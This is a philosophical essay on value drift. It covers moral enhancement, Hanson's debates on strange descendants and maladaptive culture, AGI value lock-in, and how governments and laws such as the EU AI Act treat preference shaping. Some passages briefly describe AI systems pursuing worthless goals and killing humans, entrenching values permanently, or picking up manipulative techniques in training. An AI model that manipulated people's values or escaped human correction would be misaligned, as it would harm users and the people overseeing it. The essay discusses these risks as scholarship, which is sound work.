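Other philosophers have used Cohen's principle to argue for enhancement. If machines may take over some valuable kind of work, improving people may be the best way to preserve it. A court interpreter who loves her profession might accept a drug that sharpens her memory if it kept software from replacing her. Persson and Savulescu could add that nothing valuable will survive a global catastrophe. But the more a person has to change to keep her old life, the less of that life she keeps. Cohen's principle therefore gives the interpreter reasons both for and against taking the drug, and it does not determine how much she should change to keep her job.

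### The reversal test

People may oppose these changes simply because they are used to how things are. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this in 2006. If someone thinks that raising some quality, such as intelligence, would be bad overall, ask what she thinks about lowering it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is committed to

V(x + d) < V(x) and V(x − d) < V(x),

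where x is the present level, d is the size of the change, and V is how good things are at each level. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level happened to be the best one. Unless she can explain it, we should suspect that she favours the present level because it is the present level.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a double reversal test. Suppose that a chemical in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and that people take a treatment that permanently counteracts it. Years later the chemical disappears, leaving them more intelligent than they were originally. If it would be foolish to make them less intelligent again, it is hard to see why they should not have become more intelligent in the first place.

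The test is useful against the assumption that people now care about strangers by just the right amount. Evolution may explain why people are as altruistic as they are, but what helped our ancestors leave descendants is not necessarily what is best for us. There can still be good reasons to think a particular amount is best. Liao and colleagues mention a study in which people on oxytocin were slower to stop trusting others after learning of a breach of trust, so too much trust might make people easier to swindle. The right amount could then be near the present one, although probably not exactly the same.

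Liao and colleagues try to avoid the same bias by asking which of three worlds our pre-industrial ancestors would have chosen: a sustainable world of nine billion people, most of them smaller than they would otherwise have been; an unsustainable world of nine billion people of ordinary height; or a sustainable world of six billion people of ordinary height. Some of them would plausibly have chosen the world of smaller people. But the list leaves out a world of nine billion people of ordinary height with clean electricity, which most of them would surely have preferred.

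The reversal test is less effective against Cohen. He openly gives weight to what exists, so pointing this out does not expose a mistake. After the chemical disappeared, he could consistently say that people should keep their new intelligence because it had become part of how they live. The test also does not address Lewis's complaint about power. It is objectionable for a few people to decide how intelligent everyone else will be, whether they raise the level or lower it.

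The reversal test is harder to apply when the change affects values themselves. The test assumes a single standard for judging every level of a trait. But suppose the standard depends on who is judging, and everyone rates their own level highest. A very ambitious person thinks that less ambition would be a waste and more would be exhausting. A person with little ambition thinks the same about his own level. Both fail the reversal test, and both would be equally satisfied after changing levels. The test can make them doubt their judgments, but it can't determine which way either should move.

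### Who changes whom

How strong the objections are depends on who makes the change and who has to live with it. They are weakest when people change themselves. Someone who takes a drug to become less spiteful does not rule over later generations or design a child. *Moral Enhancement* points out that she also avoids a common objection to other enhancements. A person who makes herself cleverer may beat her neighbours to the best jobs, but they are not obviously worse off if she gives herself better motives. Agar and Cohen can still advise her to think about what she might lose. She may not know what she will be like afterwards, which is a good reason to start with a low dose.

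If someone else offers her the change and she accepts, we also need to know how well she understood the offer and whether she could have refused. Carlsmith adds that the method matters. He is happy for people to try to change his mind with moral thought experiments, but not at all happy for them to do it by adjusting his neurons.

Consent may not always be necessary. In one of Carlsmith's cases, a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is a dart containing a drug that permanently makes him kind. Most people think it would be permissible to shoot him, so the dart seems permissible too. The case doesn't clearly support compulsory moral enhancement, though, because the Nazi is attacking someone. Carlsmith contrasts him with a law-abiding person who likes stacking paperclips in her back garden. Her values may be strange, but they don't threaten anyone. Most of the people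 Persson and Savulescu would like to improve are more like her, although their small contributions to climate change add up.

Children can't consent to being changed, and they have to live with other people's predictions. Parents who choose a short child for a warming world are betting on what the climate and electricity supply will be like decades from now. If cheap fusion power arrives when the child is ten, she will still be short. It would be safer to give children abilities useful in many possible futures, including the ability to question what their parents wanted for them.

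In the remaining case, nobody forces people to change, but refusing would ruin them. Voluntary schemes for the common good tend towards this, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, each person who takes a treatment loses 10 and gives everyone, herself included, a benefit of 0.1. If everybody takes it, each person gains 100 and loses 10, so she ends up 90 better off. But whatever the others do, she does better by refusing, since by taking the treatment she loses 10 and gains only 0.1 from it. If half the town volunteers, the volunteers end up with 40 and the refusers with 50. *Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas* argues that voluntary engineering for the climate will therefore be either unjust or ineffective. Only a mandatory scheme would avoid both problems, though the paper does not recommend one.

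The town could instead pay each volunteer 15. That makes the treatment worth taking for anyone who cares mainly about the money, but a family behind with the rent would find the payment much harder to turn down than a rich family would. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the poor might be unable to refuse such incentives. They suggest setting a minimum adequate height and not offering payments to people who would fall below it. This would prevent the poor from becoming too short, but it would not help a poor family whose children are tall enough to qualify and who would rather not make them shorter.

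Such a scheme can come about without anyone designing it. Suppose interpreters hear that implants are the future of their profession. Each would prefer to work without one but expects the others to get one, so nine out of ten have the operation. Clients come to expect the faster service, and the tenth interpreter can no longer find work. All nine consented, and each could truthfully say that she would have lost her job if she had refused. But they helped bring about the future they were adapting to. If they had agreed to refuse, the tenth interpreter might still have had clients.

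## Value change across generations

The nine interpreters who got implants may have grandchildren who find implants as ordinary as glasses and can't see why anyone would learn a language the slow way. The interpreters might regret that, but their regret doesn't give them a claim on what their grandchildren value. Philosophers and economists disagree about how much of a claim one generation has on the next.

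### Hanson's case for strange descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the claim is weak. His *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) starts from three assumptions: human cultures can vary enormously, they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, someone who lives to eighty could see as much cultural change as four thousand years would bring at today's pace. She would live among younger, more powerful people whose values she found bizarre. The predicted speedup is the shakiest assumption, but without it the same change would still happen over more generations.

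Hanson also thinks that arguments do little to change values. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, paraphrases debates in which Hanson explained why. Some cultures grow and attract imitators while others die out, so values tend to suit the conditions people live in. Farming favoured obedience and hierarchy, which foragers had less use for. Now that people are richer, those pressures have eased, and people are partly returning to foragers' habits, such as travel, art and democracy, though they still behave like farmers at work.

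Hanson thinks most people fear change and would have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen them. He cites nuclear energy, which the public imagined unusually vividly and largely rejected. He argues that progress might stop if people could see the future clearly and veto it. Hanson would rather have very weird descendants who spread through the galaxies than a civilisation that stays at home, controls its children and slowly decays. But in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he allows that halting change, or letting a central power approve it, "may be a proposal worth considering".

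His claim about how people would have voted is a guess. People can also reject one change and accept the next, as many countries did when they turned against nuclear power but welcomed the internet.

Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that nobody can predict what an AI will want once it has outgrown its training, so it will probably want something worthless and kill us to get it. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that this reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that biology limits how much our human descendants can change. Hanson thinks culture makes people too pliable for that, so the dispute is partly about how much culture can change people.

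### How technology does it

Selection explains why some values spread, but not how a new technology changes what someone cares about. The philosopher John Danaher and his co-author Henrik Skaug Sætra list six ways this can happen. Technology can add options or make it easier or harder to choose between them. It can make new relationships possible, change what people expect of each other in existing ones, or shift power from one side to the other. It can also change how people perceive a situation, by giving them new information or a new metaphor.

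Their 2022 case study describes four ways technology puts pressure on the values of truth and trust. First, it changes how hard they are to attain. A search engine makes it easy to check a date, for example, while video generators make it easy to fake a speech. Second, it offers substitutes. A traveller who rents a room from a stranger with 4.9 stars hardly needs to trust him, because the site would punish him for cheating her. Third, it can make truth and trust seem scarcer or more abundant, which affects how much people value them. Finally, it weakens the gatekeepers, such as newspapers, that used to vouch for what was true.

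None of this is a reason to think truth or trust matters less than people thought, but some of the resulting changes may be reasonable. If the traveller only wanted a safe night, ratings are a sensible replacement for trust. But they don't replace being treated well by someone who could have got away with cheating, and if she stops caring about that because she rarely experiences it, her values have drifted. A change that starts with circumstances can therefore still be partly a response to reasons, so Hanson contrasts the two too sharply.

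### Keeping what one values

The AI researcher Katja Grace answered Hanson that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. Hanson asked what exactly they should preserve. Someone who loves a song may not mind losing it as long as people still like hip hop. She may not mind losing hip hop if there is still music, or losing music if people still enjoy something complex that takes skill. Hanson could find no principle for deciding where to stop generalizing.

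Grace said she would be fine with enjoying different foods in future, but would not want to stop caring whether she enjoyed her food. Hanson replied that people don't know which of their values are basic, and can't tell, for example, whether they want friends in order to find a partner or a partner in order to impress their friends. Grace agreed, but was still fairly sure that a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger would leave out whatever she cared about. That seems right, because people can recognize that something they value is missing without being able to describe it.

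Hanson also argues that loyalty to one's own generation doesn't make evolutionary sense. Favouring one's family spreads one's genes, but favouring people born in the same decade over everyone later spreads neither genes nor ideas. This is a poor reason to give up a loyalty, since nobody thinks people should stop nursing dying friends, even though doing so may spread neither.

Hanson's argument about fairness is stronger. Suppose engineers in 1960 had decided what all later computers could be like. Grace pointed out that those engineers did build the computers they wanted. Hanson agreed, but said they had not tried to constrain everyone who came after them. Similarly, parents can raise their children to love music without trying to ensure that nobody ever stops loving it. Grace's principle gives people a good reason to pass on their values, but it doesn't show that they may bind all later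 generations to them.

### Progress or drift

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that past changes are as alarming as Hanson suggests. He thinks an average ancient Greek brought to the present would be shocked at first, but would come to see a lot of good in it and, on reflection, accept most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson answered that the Greek would still be appalled that people no longer worship his gods, honour their ancestors or defer to their elders, and that they put romance before duty to family. Mowshowitz replied that much ancient worship was a kind of bargain, so a Greek who learned that Apollo had nothing to offer might stop worshipping him without regret.

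The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also debated Hanson, suggested that Plato might find the present ordinary after living in it for a decade. But a decade is also long enough for Plato to adopt the opinions of the people around him. If he would get used to a brutal dictatorship equally well, his approval of the present proves little. His approval would mean more if the arguments persuaded him before he had friends he wanted to please.

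Our own approval is even weaker evidence. Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad that the process that produced them didn't produce people with other values. Descendants who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. He thinks the better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't give us values more like their own. If Aristotle would come to see that slavery is wrong, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

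Looking back can also make random change look like progress. Suppose each generation's values move one step left or right along a line, decided by a coin toss. After n generations, they are typically about √n steps from where they started. A historian in the latest generation will find that people 100 generations back were about 10 steps from her own values, people 25 generations back about 5, and people 4 generations back about 2. Humanity will seem to her to have been steadily approaching the right answer.

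There are better signs to look for, though none is conclusive.

| Evidence | If people responded to good reasons | If values followed circumstances | If values changed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societies living in different conditions | They tend to agree in the end | They go on disagreeing | They spread apart |
| The conditions behind a change disappear | The change mostly lasts | The change tends to reverse | There is no pattern |
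| Earlier people hear the facts and arguments | Many change their minds | Few do until their own lives change | Few do |
| Later people judge their own values | They approve | They approve | They approve |

The turn against slavery does fairly well on these tests. Britain gave up a profitable trade, and John Newton, a former slave ship captain, campaigned against it. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that abolition was far from inevitable and depended on a particular campaign, but a change can depend on luck and still be a response to reasons, just as a theorem can go unproved for centuries. It is much harder to show that putting romance before family duty was progress, since this change spread along with wages that let young people leave home.

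Selection and moral progress are also compatible. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that cultural evolution explains the origins of welcome moral changes, and that the case for moral decline is weak. He also denies that moral progress requires moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If he is right, a norm could spread because it helped a society to thrive, and people could then keep it because they saw what was good about it.

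### Hanson's later worry

Hanson has since become much more worried about culture. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares it to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can correct the steering fast enough. Cultures stay adapted when there are many of them and the badly adapted ones fail. Three hundred years ago, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures faced frequent famine, war and disease. Now one elite culture dominates and changes fast, and cultures rarely die out. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, adds that reason is not the main cause of the rapid changes in norms.

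Low birth rates are his main example. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, until innovation stops. Small religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every twenty years, would take over in a few centuries. Fifteen doublings would turn 300,000 people into nearly ten billion if the birth rate held up and few people left. He expects these groups to build a rich, peaceful monoculture of their own and repeat the same mistake.

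Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean change that selection no longer keeps in check. Value drift is broader because it also includes cases where selection favours values that nobody chose and that have no good reasons behind them.

Hanson's earlier and later views are consistent as an account of how culture works. He used to be relaxed about change because he expected selection to weed out the worst of it, and he is worried now because selection has weakened. His advice is less consistent. He tells people who fear AI not to demand that their descendants share their values, yet he wants his own descendants to have more children and keep innovating. His earlier argument gives him no obvious reason to object if the Amish inherit the Earth, since they would also be our strange descendants.

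Hanson replies in *Our Big Oops* that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs them to be adaptive. That is true, but people want more from their descendants than survival. Hanson lists more leisure and democracy and less war among the changes that may be maladaptive, and many parents would choose them anyway. He also admitted to Mowshowitz that a vastly uniform future would disappoint him, because he hopes for something complex and interesting. So he too has picked a level of abstraction between the song and music in general, though a very high one.

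He has no attractive remedy. Splitting the world into isolated cultures would slow innovation, and reviving poverty, war and disease would be horrible. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as feeling "betrayed and adrift" because he loves the culture he has lost faith in. His position is honest but odd for someone who thought other people worried too much about strange values.

### Lock-in and the narrow target

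MacAskill worries that values could stop changing altogether. Until now, no group has managed to fix its values permanently, because rulers die, empires fall and children rebel. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a human range of abilities, could change this. Such AI could store a detailed description of someone's values without error and run institutions that pursued them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The paper claims that this is technologically feasible, but does not predict that anyone will do it.

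In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that such lasting effects are likely, and likely soon, because people will have more control over the future and fewer events will disrupt their plans. He thinks these effects matter more because some futures in which humanity survives would be much better than others. Even a rich, free and peaceful society could lose most of what it might have achieved through a single moral mistake, such as creating vast numbers of digital minds and treating them as tools even though they could suffer.

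A made-up calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that the value of a future depends on ten things, such as freedom, knowledge and the treatment of animals, and that a society gets each of them 80 per cent right. If the ten simply add up, its future is 80 per cent as good as the best one. If they multiply, it is only

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

times as good. Multiplication makes sense where one failure spoils everything else, as when a civilisation has splendid art but nobody conscious to enjoy it. It makes less sense for most pairs of goods, since friendship doesn't become worthless in a society that is bad at physics. How narrow the target is therefore depends on how often one good spoils without another, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

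The narrower the range of values that would lead to a good future, the more tempting it is for people today to control what later generations value. Nick Bostrom has recommended concentrating on avoiding existential catastrophes, such as extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that many other ways of improving the future may be about as valuable. If later generations were bound to find good values for themselves, ensuring that they existed would mostly be enough. If they might fail to, people today have more reason to influence their values, but may be no better at identifying good ones.

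### How much control is decent

Carlsmith accepts some of this reasoning. If human values would drift until the future was worthless even by our considered standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence it. Hanson can't easily object, because he thinks that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should follow their example by not controlling our descendants. Carlsmith notes that following it would likely leave us horrified by our descendants, even on reflection.

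But Carlsmith also shows where the wish for control can lead. Yudkowsky has argued that losing just one human value could ruin the future. If people lost the capacity for boredom, for instance, they might replay one perfect experience forever. Some of Carlsmith's friends think such a future would be fine. If small differences in values are fatal, those friends threaten the future Yudkowsky wants, and so does nearly everyone else. Even a person's later self would be a threat, because reading a book or falling in love might change her slightly, so she could safely give power only to the person she is now.

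Nobody holds this view, and Carlsmith doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. But it shows that something is wrong with asking whose values would be good enough to rule everything. People who disagree about religion live peacefully as neighbors, partly because neither can impose their views on the other. Carlsmith suggests treating the problem more as one of balancing power than of matching values. A balance isn't enough by itself, since power could be balanced among machines that all pursued pointless goals. People with decent values also need enough power to protect themselves.

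Present people can still argue, teach, write books and stop anyone from seizing the future. Making their values impossible to revise is different, because it takes from later people the power that the balance was supposed to protect. *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open, and these seem a fair compromise. A generation that is unsure of its values can bind its children for a while, for example with a constitution that expires. Mowshowitz would go further and accept some form of global governance to prevent an AI disaster, though he broadly agrees with Hanson about the dangers of such governance.

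### Who could complain?

If the control fails, or nobody tries it, and values change for the worse, Parfit's non-identity problem makes it hard to say whom the change harms. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. Large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the change had not happened.

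A hypothetical woman, Ines, is born in 2200 into a society that has lost interest in truth. Her life is pleasant and worth living. She can't say she would have been better off if people had kept caring about truth, because then she would not have been born. If an action wrongs someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been, nobody has wronged Ines.

Parfit thought that a choice can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people would live either way, he thought it worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. This works well for poverty or pollution, but changes in values raise the old difficulty of comparing lives that people judge by different standards. Ines may rate her own life at 8 out of 10 and a life devoted to truth at 5. The person who would have lived instead might have devoted their life to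 truth, rating it at 8 and a life like Ines's at 5. A hedonist can still compare how pleasant the two lives are, and an objective list theorist can say that Ines is missing something. A preference theorist has only each person's rating of their own life, which is 8 in both cases.

The problem does not arise for people who exist before the change. If a school tutor gradually made a living child indifferent to truth, the child could complain that she would have been better off otherwise. Older people may have a complaint too. Someone who spent forty years on a dictionary has a reason to mind if the next generation lets the language die. But a grandfather's wish that his granddaughter marry within the faith gives her at most a reason to listen to him, and the hopes of a whole generation are unlikely to oblige its descendants to do much more.

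Descendants like Ines can also have complaints that don't depend on comparing two lives. A man whose great-grandparents met on a plantation would never have existed without slavery, but anyone who enslaves him still wrongs him. Similarly, if officials punish Ines as an adult for questioning her society's values, they wrong her, even though she owes her existence to the people who fixed those values. If the values merely drifted and nobody stops her from changing her mind, the world may be worse than it could have been, but it is hard to identify anyone who has wronged her.

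## What governments may do about changing preferences

The officials who fixed the values of Ines's society could defend themselves by saying that nearly every citizen supports them. Popular support usually helps to justify a government, but it counts for much less when the government's own schools, laws and machines taught people what to support.

### The circle of consent

Most theories justify a government by its citizens' consent or welfare. But policies help shape both what citizens consent to and what they want, and on preference theories of welfare, what they want affects what is good for them. So a government helps shape the standard by which people judge it.

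*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) discusses a plan that Ljubljana, the capital of Slovenia, announced in 2007, which included closing the city centre to cars. Many people protested, but approval was high once the cars had gone. Residents may have learned that the shops would survive, which would be a change of belief. But they may also have acquired a taste for quiet streets, or they may like whatever they currently have.

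A hypothetical city of 100,000 voters shows why the difference matters. Its council can either close the centre to cars or build more roads. Everyone already knows the facts, and only their tastes change.

| When people vote | For a car-free centre | For more roads |
|---|---|---|
| Before the council does anything | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Ten years after it closes the centre | 65,000 | 35,000 |
| Ten years after it builds the roads | 25,000 | 75,000 |

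The car-free centre loses if judged by voters' old preferences but wins if judged by their new ones. If a mayor closed the centre to cars anyway and won the next election, her win would not prove her right, because the voters would also have thanked a mayor who built roads. By Howard's comparison, their approval is therefore no evidence for either policy. Choosing the policy with the bigger majority afterwards would not help, because a policy can gain that majority by changing people's tastes, whatever its merits.

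Governments influence the preferences by which people judge them, but this does not make every government unjustified. Everyone's preferences come from somewhere, and a vote can still help justify a policy if people have heard the case against it and can vote out the politicians behind it. Voters who disagree about cars may also agree that an elected council should decide. This agreement does not fully solve the problem, because governments also influence whether people care about fair elections. But a government has much less control over how people judge it when its opponents run some of the schools and newspapers.

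### Neutrality between ways of life

Liberal philosophers such as Ronald Dworkin have argued that a government should be neutral, meaning it should not act on the view that one way of life is better than another. Its policies can't be neutral in their effects, since a new railway, for example, suits some ways of life better than others. Defenders of neutrality therefore usually apply it to the government's reasons. On this view, a council may close the city centre to cars because exhaust fumes make people ill, but not because cyclists lead better lives than motorists.

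Neutrality is attractive here because it forbids officials to reshape citizens' preferences to match their own. But neutral reasons can fail to settle a choice. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, imagine a planner designing an urban district that must eventually run without fossil fuels. She can build it around electric cars or around walking and public transport, and both would be clean. Whichever she builds, its residents will probably learn to like it. Research they cite found that people who move from a city with good public transport to one that depends on cars tend to own fewer vehicles, perhaps because they keep their old habits, though they may have picked up those habits from their neighbours rather than from the transport system.

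A government can't avoid shaping people's preferences by doing nothing, because existing roads also shape what people want. Mattauch and Hepburn argue that a government that declines to influence people's surroundings endorses the influence those surroundings already have.

A neutral planner can still decide on grounds such as cost, safety and the needs of people who can't drive. She could also build some of each. So neutrality is workable more often than this objection suggests. Its more serious weakness is that it restricts only what officials aim at. A government could give neutral reasons for every policy for fifty years and still cause value drift that nobody intended or considered as a whole.

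### Sunstein on existing preferences

In "Preferences and Politics" (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that governments should not automatically defer to people's existing preferences. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a reply to a related essay of his, identifies his target in its abstract as "subjective welfarism", the view that government should base its decisions only on people's private preferences.

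He argues in part that the law itself influences those preferences. People often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Suppose the residents near a factory would together pay €20,000 for clean air if the factory had a right to pollute, but would demand €50,000 to give up a right to clean air. A €30,000 filter would look inefficient if the factory started with the right, but worth buying if the residents did. The government therefore can't decide who should have the right by measuring how much people value clean air, because how much they value it depends on who has the right. Sunstein's 1993 working paper *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* takes up the same theme.

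He described three kinds of case in which a democracy may override the preferences people show as consumers. Citizens may vote for something they don't buy, such as serious broadcasting that they rarely watch, because it reflects their aspirations. Injustice or a lack of opportunities may have shaped what they want, or a habit or addiction may lead someone through a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards.

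The case of addiction is the easiest to accept, because a smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes shares the government's aim. The case of aspirations is more doubtful. If laws and schools shape what people buy, they also shape how people vote, so it isn't obvious why votes should count for more than purchases. Voting for documentaries also takes little commitment, since one vote hardly ever decides anything, whereas watching them takes up an evening. Sunstein can answer that citizens have to defend their political views to each other, which lets other people expose bad reasons. This is a good answer where debate is open, but where the government controls the debate, political preferences deserve less trust than consumer choices.

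### Promoting worthwhile lives

A perfectionist government promotes ways of life because they are good, whether or not people currently want them. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a moderate version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought people should direct their own lives but need worthwhile options to choose from, and that a government may help provide these. For example, it can subsidise the theatre without forcing anyone to go.

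Perfectionism avoids the circularity because it holds that the theatre's value does not depend on how many people like it. It would also help the last man's grandchildren, whose theatres closed for lack of demand. A perfectionist government could keep one open and pay someone to teach the craft, in case a child wanted to learn it.

But officials can be wrong about what is worthwhile, and reasonable people disagree about it. Democracies usually limit the damage by letting voters remove a government whose ideals they find oppressive or silly. A government that can change what people want can escape this check. A ministry that mistakenly thought military glory was the highest good could raise a generation that agreed, and then nobody would vote against it. Perfectionist policies are therefore safer and easier to defend when they only add options than when they directly change what people want.

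### Adding up costs when tastes change

Economists often treat people's preferences as fixed and recommend whatever policy best satisfies them. In 1998 the economist Samuel Bowles surveyed evidence that markets and other institutions change what people want. He wrote that because our preferences affect other people, "how we acquire them is a matter of public concern". Mattauch and Hepburn argue that if policies change the preferences welfare economists use to evaluate them, the evaluation is unsound.

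VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* points out that a policy to reduce meat eating can count as a loss of welfare if people have a strong and unchanging taste for meat. But tastes do change, and the abstract of *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* notes that this is partly why the campaigns against smoking and drink-driving succeeded.

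With made-up figures, suppose a limit on meat costs a meat lover the equivalent of €100 a year in lost enjoyment and is worth €60 a year to everyone else. By her old preferences, it does €40 of net harm every year for as long as it lasts. Now suppose she misses meat less as time goes on, so that her loss falls by €10 a year until it settles at €20. By the preferences she has each year, the net result is

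−40, −30, −20, −10, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40,

which adds up to zero after nine years. From then on, the policy does €40 of good every year.

The same figures fit a different policy. A factory gains €60 a year by polluting a river, and a swimmer loses €100 worth of pleasure. After a few years of swimming in an indoor pool, she hardly thinks about the river, and her loss settles at €20. If we go by her current preferences, the pollution eventually becomes a net gain too. We can't tell from these numbers, or from those for Bob and Diana, which change was an improvement.

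Mattauch and Hepburn consider several solutions. Economists could ask people which preferences they would like to have, but people may have no view, and nobody can ask those born after the trams are running. Economists could instead look for fundamental preferences, such as comfort, reliability and privacy, and treat a liking for cars or trams as superficial. This is promising, though a wish for comfort doesn't determine every detail of a tram network, and even fundamental preferences can shift over a century. For example, a generation might become much more afraid of risk than its grandparents.

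They could also measure happiness directly, a standard that stays the same when tastes change. But economists can't forecast what will make people happy in 2080. Another problem, raised in *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026), is that institutions may also shape the aspirations against which people judge their lives. A school that lowered its pupils' hopes might raise their reported satisfaction. Mattauch and Hepburn still lean towards fundamental preferences or a direct measure such as happiness, though they admit that neither is entirely satisfactory.

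*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* proposes living with the uncertainty. Where preferences depend on the policy, economists should describe them as a range. In one example, the government might let shops sell only an efficient model of some appliance. The model has an equal chance of saving its owner €1,500 or losing her €1,000. Before the rule, the purchase feels like a gamble, and she minds losses twice as much as she enjoys gains. After the rule, the gamble is normal and she weighs both equally. The appliance is then worth

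0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 2 × 1,000 = −€250

by her old preferences, and

0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = €250

by her new ones. All her preferences show is that the effect on her welfare lies somewhere between these figures. The article therefore treats preferences as evidence of welfare, not as what welfare consists in, and adds other evidence. This is more honest than picking one figure. But the more a policy changes people, the wider the range is likely to be, and the more depends on which other evidence the officials decide to admit.

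### What existing laws protect

None of these positions establishes exactly where a regulator should draw the line, but lawmakers have acted anyway. Some laws protect a person's choices and others protect the integrity of her mind, but it is harder to protect the way she forms her values.

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only when four conditions are all met.

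1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The result is significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to be.

A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, nobody need have intended the manipulation, because a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training. The guidelines also mention techniques that affect "value- and opinion-formation" without people noticing. The guidelines are not binding, as the German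 regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

Although the European Commission says the ban can apply to techniques that people know about but can't resist, the ban would not cover Leo, the honest persuader nobody can resist, if he were an AI system. It does not cover lawful persuasion, and coming to love jazz is not a significant harm. The article mainly protects informed choice, and it protects the formation of values only where a change in them leads to a harmful decision.

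*Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as treatment given with explicit consent, or common and legitimate advertising. The ban would therefore not restrict Mr. B.'s doctors or most companies that try to create demand for their products.

The ban has been little tested so far. According to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government summary from June 2026, the Commission had no reported breaches to learn from. The Commission intends to monitor chatbots for self-help and emotional support. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the amendments that lawmakers adopted in July 2026 add bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans address serious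 harms but not influence on values. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

Chile has approached the issue by protecting mental integrity. Since 2021 its constitution has required the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied this to Emotiv, an American company that sells a headset for recording the brain's electrical signals. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought a headset and objected to the company keeping his data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete it. The headset recorded his brain activity but did not change what he wanted, so the case offers little guidance on devices that do. The constitution could plausibly cover such a device, but it would be much harder to apply to a persuasive video.

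UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, UNESCO asks governments to protect freedom of thought and mental privacy, and advises against non-therapeutic uses on children, whose brains are still developing. The advice on children comes closer to protecting how values form, since people form many of their values in childhood. But the recommendation is not binding, and it covers only technology that reads or alters the nervous system, which excludes conversational technology such as chatbots.

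China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from aiming to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. It required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave a companion service, and training data that fitted "core socialist values". Of these four instruments, the draft dealt most directly with what people come to want, partly by having the state say what they should value.

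| Instrument | What it mainly protects | When it reaches the formation of values |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Informed choice | When the change leads to a harmful decision |
| Chile's constitution | The mind's integrity and brain data | When a device acts on the brain |
| UNESCO's recommendation | The mind's integrity and freedom of thought | When neurotechnology causes the change |
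| China's draft rules | Users' independence and the state's values | When a service makes people dependent or conflicts with official values |

A change that is slow, welcome and harmless by present standards could escape all four. A companion app might tell no lies, read no brain signals, remind people that it is a machine and be easy to close. Its users might enjoy half an hour a day with it and, over fifteen years, gradually lose patience with friends who are moody or need help moving house. None of them would have made a harmful decision or become dependent on the app in any ordinary sense. Kirk and colleagues found that people were more interested in AI companionship after a month with a warm chatbot, but found no measurable effect on emotional or social health that a regulator could have acted on.

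It would be a mistake to ban everything that changes people's values slowly and agreeably, because novels, cities and marriages do this too. To ban a companion app but not novels, a law would have to specify which changes in values are bad, and the government would then be deciding what its citizens should value.

### Safeguards that leave the values open

Procedural safeguards are more modest. They limit how anyone, including the government, may change what people want, without laying down what people should want.

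One option is to keep changes reversible. Stockholm tried a charge on cars entering the city for seven months in 2006, then switched it off and held a referendum several weeks later. A narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring the charge back. Switching it off first was a sensible precaution against voters simply approving whatever was in place, though it could not undo any change in their tastes. For a larger change, different districts could try different policies, and people who had lived under more than one could compare them.

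A right to go back to an older way of doing things is of little use if nobody still knows how. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals where young radiologists learn to read scans from an AI system's annotations while their seniors get out of practice. Such a hospital could switch the system off, but nobody there could do the work as well as before. A government that wants to keep a choice open may have to pay a few people to keep practising the alternative.

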